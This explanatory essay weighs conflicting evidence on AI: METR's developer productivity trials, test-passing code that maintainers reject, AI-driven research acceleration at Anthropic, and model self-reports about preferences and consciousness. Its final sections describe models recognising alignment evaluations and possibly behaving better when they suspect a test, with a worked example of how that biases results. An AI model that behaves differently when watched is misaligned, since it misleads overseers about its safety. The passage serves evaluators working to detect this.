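METR described the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The sixteen developers each had long experience with an *open-source* project (software whose code anyone can read and help write). They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly ones they could finish in an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in.

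The random choice matters because developers who decided for themselves might use AI mainly for easy tasks, and finishing those quickly would make it look as if AI had saved time. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to forecast the result.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning researchers' forecast | 38% less |
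| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured increase in time runs from 2 to 39 per cent. The trial was therefore good evidence against all four estimates, but weak evidence about the exact size of the slowdown.

The developers were surprisingly wrong about how long their work would have taken without AI. If a task took 119 minutes with AI, the measured effect implies that it would have taken 100 minutes without it, but a developer who believed in a 20 per cent saving would have guessed about 149. People who report that AI saves them time assume they can estimate this, but these developers couldn't, even for work they knew very well.

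METR considered three explanations for the clash with benchmarks.

1. The trial underestimated AI, because of some flaw in its method or because its setting was unusual.
2. Benchmarks and personal accounts overestimated AI.
3. All the methods were right about different kinds of work.

The third explanation is plausible because a coding benchmark usually gives an AI model a self-contained problem to solve alone, while the trial measured how much AI helped an expert in a large, mature project. METR thought the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI's code had all probably contributed to the slowdown. A model that takes 30 minutes to do a job saves time for a newcomer who would need four hours, but not for an expert who would need 20 minutes. Its benchmark score would be the same in both cases, so predicting the time saved also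 requires knowing how fast the person works.

If this explanation is right, developers who are new to a project should gain more from the same tools on the same tasks. The trial could not test this because everyone in it was an expert.

### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including *agents*, which can edit files and run programs by themselves. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4 per cent reduction, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase.

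Both intervals include zero effect. However, the result for the returning developers differs from the 2025 result by about 2.3 standard errors, if we treat the two estimates as independent and compare them on a logarithmic scale. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in forty. Better AI could explain the difference, but so could METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour or the change in the choice of tasks.

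The choice of tasks was the bigger problem. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. Other developers refused to join. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

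Suppose, for example, that every task takes 100 minutes without AI, and that AI halves the time for four tasks in ten and saves 10 per cent on the rest. The average saving is 26 per cent. If developers submit only the other six tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent, however many developers take part.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, gives some evidence that the missing tasks matter. It estimates that AI saved 6 per cent of the time over all tasks but 12 per cent on those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, even though the 2025 group had misjudged its overall effect. The tasks that developers kept back were probably ones on which AI would have saved more time.

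Agents also made it harder to record how long each task took. A developer who finishes three tasks in an hour by running agents side by side could enter 60 minutes for each task or 20. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low and that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much more.

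METR's ideas for a better trial each have a drawback. If METR assigns the tasks itself, developers can't hold back the ones that suit AI, but the tasks may no longer resemble their normal work. If it assigns each developer to work with or without AI throughout the trial, developers have less reason to be selective about tasks, but even more of those who like AI will refuse to take part.

A shorter working time may not add much value, either. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (how much useful work people get done). Suppose an analyst uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour instead of ten hours by hand, a tenfold gain in speed. If only two of those charts were needed, and without AI the analyst would have spent the hour making just those two, there is no gain in value. Treating a gain in speed as a gain in output assumes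 that people would have done the same work without AI.

### Passing tests and passing review

People also disagree with automatic tests about whether an AI model's code is good enough to use. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects, an agent proposes a change to the code, and a program runs tests to see whether the change solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer would read the change before deciding whether to accept it. METR asked maintainers to review changes that had passed the tests. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, they would have rejected roughly half.

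If 80 per cent of an agent's changes pass the tests and maintainers would accept half of those, only 40 per cent are ready to use. This comparison is easier to interpret than the developer trial because the model, the problem and the code were the same and only the scoring changed. The gap can't come from easier tasks or from a person slowing the model down.

Tests run code on particular inputs and check the output. They can't show whether another programmer will understand the code, whether it repeats code already in the project, or whether it includes the documentation and new tests the project requires. They can also miss errors on inputs nobody thought to try. Using the pass rate as a measure of useful work assumes that the tests cover everything a maintainer cares about.

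METR had seen a similar gap the year before on some of the tasks from its own trial. In a progress report, METR (2025) says that an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. This helps explain the original puzzle, since benchmark-style scoring gave a favourable result even on tasks where AI slowed people down. However, the set of tasks was small, and the review did not measure how long the developers would have needed to repair the code.

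That last point limits the newer result as well. One rejected change might need a single comment and another might need rewriting from the start, but both count as failures. METR's conclusion is about agents that get no human feedback, but a maintainer can normally send a change back for correction. A better measure of usefulness would compare the time a person needs to make the agent's code acceptable with the time needed to write it without AI.

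### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic

METR faced a larger version of the same problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied Anthropic from the inside. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, records of code, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

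The available measures of the speed-up give very different numbers.

| Measure | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times the earlier rate (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with the newest model | about 12 times |
| Code that each contributor adds per day | 8 times as much as before AI |
| METR's overall judgement of the pace of progress | about 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

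According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system. It was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons: people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

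The figures of 12 and 2 could both be right. Suppose that half the time needed to develop a model goes on people's work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes people's work 12 times faster but doesn't shorten the wait, development takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 0.54, of its former time, which makes it 1.85 times as fast. If waiting accounts for only a fifth of the time, the same gain makes development 3.75 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with a doubling, as METR says, but they add little support for it because they are also compatible with many other figures.

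The amount of code has the same weakness, because people can write more of it without getting more done. In one of METR's notes, Thomas Kwa used standard economic assumptions to argue that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is much less than an eightfold gain, and it still describes individual researchers rather than the company.

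Most of the public case for a doubling therefore depends on the index. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by including newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an analysis by thezvi that quotes METR's summary at length, argues that the newer points no longer fit a rival reading of the data, in which progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and then returned to its old rate. That reading would still be possible with public models alone.

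But the steps of the index may not be equal, so capability may not be growing 1.9 times as fast even if points are. The comparison also depends on the earlier period, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 1.3 times Anthropic's actual rate in that period, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times.

METR limits its conclusion to *well-specified tasks*, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. This is the right limit, given how many test-passing changes maintainers reject. Progress on other work has not necessarily been slower. If people can still use about half of the test-passing work, usable work will grow in proportion to the number of passes. The doubling would be misleading about practical work if that share were falling as scores rose. METR also says the index might be too low because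 it has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It estimates that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from using AI, but describes this figure as very uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20 per cent without AI. METR says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Nobody tested the effect of AI by randomly assigning some of Anthropic's teams to work without it.

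METR's staff did not agree about all of this. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, says that much of the confidential evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it. Most of the METR staff on the project nevertheless came to believe in a doubling. They had thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gives diminishing returns, so it is unlikely that they reached this conclusion by stopping once they found what they expected.

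Outsiders can't repeat that judgement because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the evidence would help other companies go faster. METR's staff could compare many kinds of evidence, but the public can see only the index and a few polls, and has to rely on METR's account of the rest. Agreement among the unpublished measures adds to a reader's confidence only as far as the reader trusts METR.

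Even so, METR's judgement is better evidence than the company's alone, because METR had already disputed Anthropic's public account twice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low and found that the company's report did not adequately support it. METR later said that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration.

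### Preferences, personality and consciousness

People roughly agree on what a good result is in coding, but they agree much less on what it would mean for a language model to have preferences or a personality. Researchers have nevertheless begun to compare models' self-reports with their behavior.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked models which topics they preferred, then observed which topics the models chose in conversation and while moving through a virtual environment. They also attached costs and rewards to some of the choices. Stated preferences and choices correlated reliably, though more strongly for some models and conditions than for others. A questionnaire about well-being, which covered matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, gave less stable results. Models' answers changed when Tagliabue and Dung reworded the questions without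 changing their meaning.

The correlation between statements and choices is evidence of a consistent pattern. Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether the pattern is a preference in the sense that matters for well-being. The two measures may also be wrong for the same reason. Language models learn from text in which people who say they love philosophy go on to talk about philosophy, so a model could match its choices to its statements just by imitating such people.

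One way to test a model's self-reports is to change them and see whether its behaviour changes too. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) did this for personality, using standard questionnaires and tasks that tested behaviour such as taking risks or agreeing with a user for the sake of it. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made the questionnaire answers more stable and more like human patterns, but the answers did not reliably predict behaviour. Telling a model to adopt a certain personality moved its answers in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour in the tasks.

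These results are less contradictory than they look. Tagliabue and Dung asked models about the same topics the models could then choose, while a personality questionnaire asks about general habits and the tasks test particular actions. Partly for this reason, questionnaires and laboratory tasks on risk-taking also correlate weakly in humans. But a person who agrees with "I often take risks" can remember taking some, whereas a model usually has no memory of its earlier conversations, so its answer can't summarize how it behaved in them. Giving a model a human questionnaire assumes that its answers have the same source as a person's.

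Stability under rewording doesn't solve this problem. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with three questions related to theories of consciousness, each in five wordings. They scored every answer from 0 to 1 and calculated

r = m − 0.7 × √v

where m is the average over the five wordings and v is the variance. The second term lowers the score of a model whose results depend on the wording. For one question m was 0.867 and v was 0.0194, which makes r about 0.77. The average r for the three questions was 0.80, and asking the model to play a fully conscious being changed it by only 0.01.

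Hughes and Nguyen then changed the conditions in four ways and predicted what should happen if the scores reflected something stable in the model. They made the model's choice of words more random, cut off part of the earlier conversation, described the model in ways that played its abilities up or down, and told it to contradict what it had said about itself. All four predictions failed, three of them badly enough to count as reversals under the rules they had set.

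The steady scores and the failed predictions are compatible, because answers were scored on specific claims, admissions of uncertainty and consistency. A careful answer can have these qualities whatever it concludes. An answer that the model probably has no experiences and an answer that it may have some could both get full marks. The scores could therefore stay the same when the questions were reworded, even if the model's description of itself changed.

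Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge another weakness in the scoring. GPT-5.2 Pro was both the judge and the model under test, so any tendency to favour its own style could raise every score. The failed predictions are also weak evidence because they come from only three questions. Two of these started with exactly the same r, so even a tiny change could reverse their order, and a reversal was one of the signs of failure in the test of randomness.

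Their best decision was not to give a probability that the model is conscious. Their full method also uses evidence about the model's internal workings and a check on how far an answer's style influences human judges, and they had neither. They could have averaged the evidence they had into a probability, but only by assuming that the missing evidence and check would have made no difference.

### When a model can recognize a test

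All tests of a model before its release assume that it behaves the same way in testing as in use. This assumption is safe for a thermometer, whose reading depends on the temperature of the bath and not on why someone is measuring it. But a language model responds to text, and the text of a test may contain signs that it is a test, which could change how the model behaves.

These signs matter most in *alignment evaluations*, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by offering it a chance to deceive someone. In a note from November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of METR used AI agents to examine 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December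 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. A model might notice that a test is artificial and behave exactly as it would anywhere else. But if it does act on it, the effect on the results could be large. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and in 0.1 per cent when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test cases, evaluators will record a rate of

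0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.3%

If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be about 17 times higher.

This could bias every alignment evaluation in the same direction, so reassuring results from ten different teams would be no evidence against it.

Evaluators can look separately at the cases where the model shows no suspicion. In the example, 1,000 test cases would include about 40 of these, with two broken rules among them. This sample is small, and the model may have suspicions that it doesn't express. Evaluators can also give the model the same task with the signs of a test removed or made more obvious, changing one feature at a time. If the model's behaviour changes, they have found the error and can begin to estimate its size. If it doesn't, they have some support for the assumption, at least for signs of that kind.

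Records of ordinary use are a more independent check. The AI tools in METR's developer trial were doing real work on real projects, with few signs that they were being tested. But serious misbehaviour may be too rare to show up in a few hundred tasks, and users may not notice it when it happens. Problems found in ordinary use are also found too late to prevent a model's release, so a company might begin with a small group of users and monitor use closely.

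### What to do with conflicting results

When an AI system has a high test score and enthusiastic users but a disappointing field trial, an evaluator can apply the general tests for tracing a disagreement, but some steps are especially useful with AI.

1. Write down what each number measures, including which version of the model, who was using it and what counted as success. "Passes 80 per cent of tests" and "saves 4 per cent of the time" don't conflict until somebody adds an assumption that connects them. Write that assumption down too.
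2. Rescore the work that already exists before running anything new. Asking a maintainer to read fifty changes that passed the tests is much cheaper than a trial, and it shows how much of the gap comes from the scoring.
3. Find out which people and tasks are missing. If developers keep back the tasks where AI helps most, the estimate is probably too low, and more tasks chosen in the same way won't correct it.
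4. Compare people's estimates with a clock on at least a few tasks. If they are wrong by 40 percentage points there, as in 2025, don't use their estimates to settle the dispute.
5. Look for an error that could affect all the results together, such as a model that recognizes tests or a judge from the same family as the model under test. Then get at least one piece of evidence which that error couldn't have produced.
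6. If the conflict remains, report the results separately and decide according to the cost of being wrong. A company choosing a coding assistant can go by the trial and change its mind next month. A developer deciding whether to release a model that may behave differently outside tests can't undo the harm so easily, and should plan for the worse result until somebody has explained the difference.
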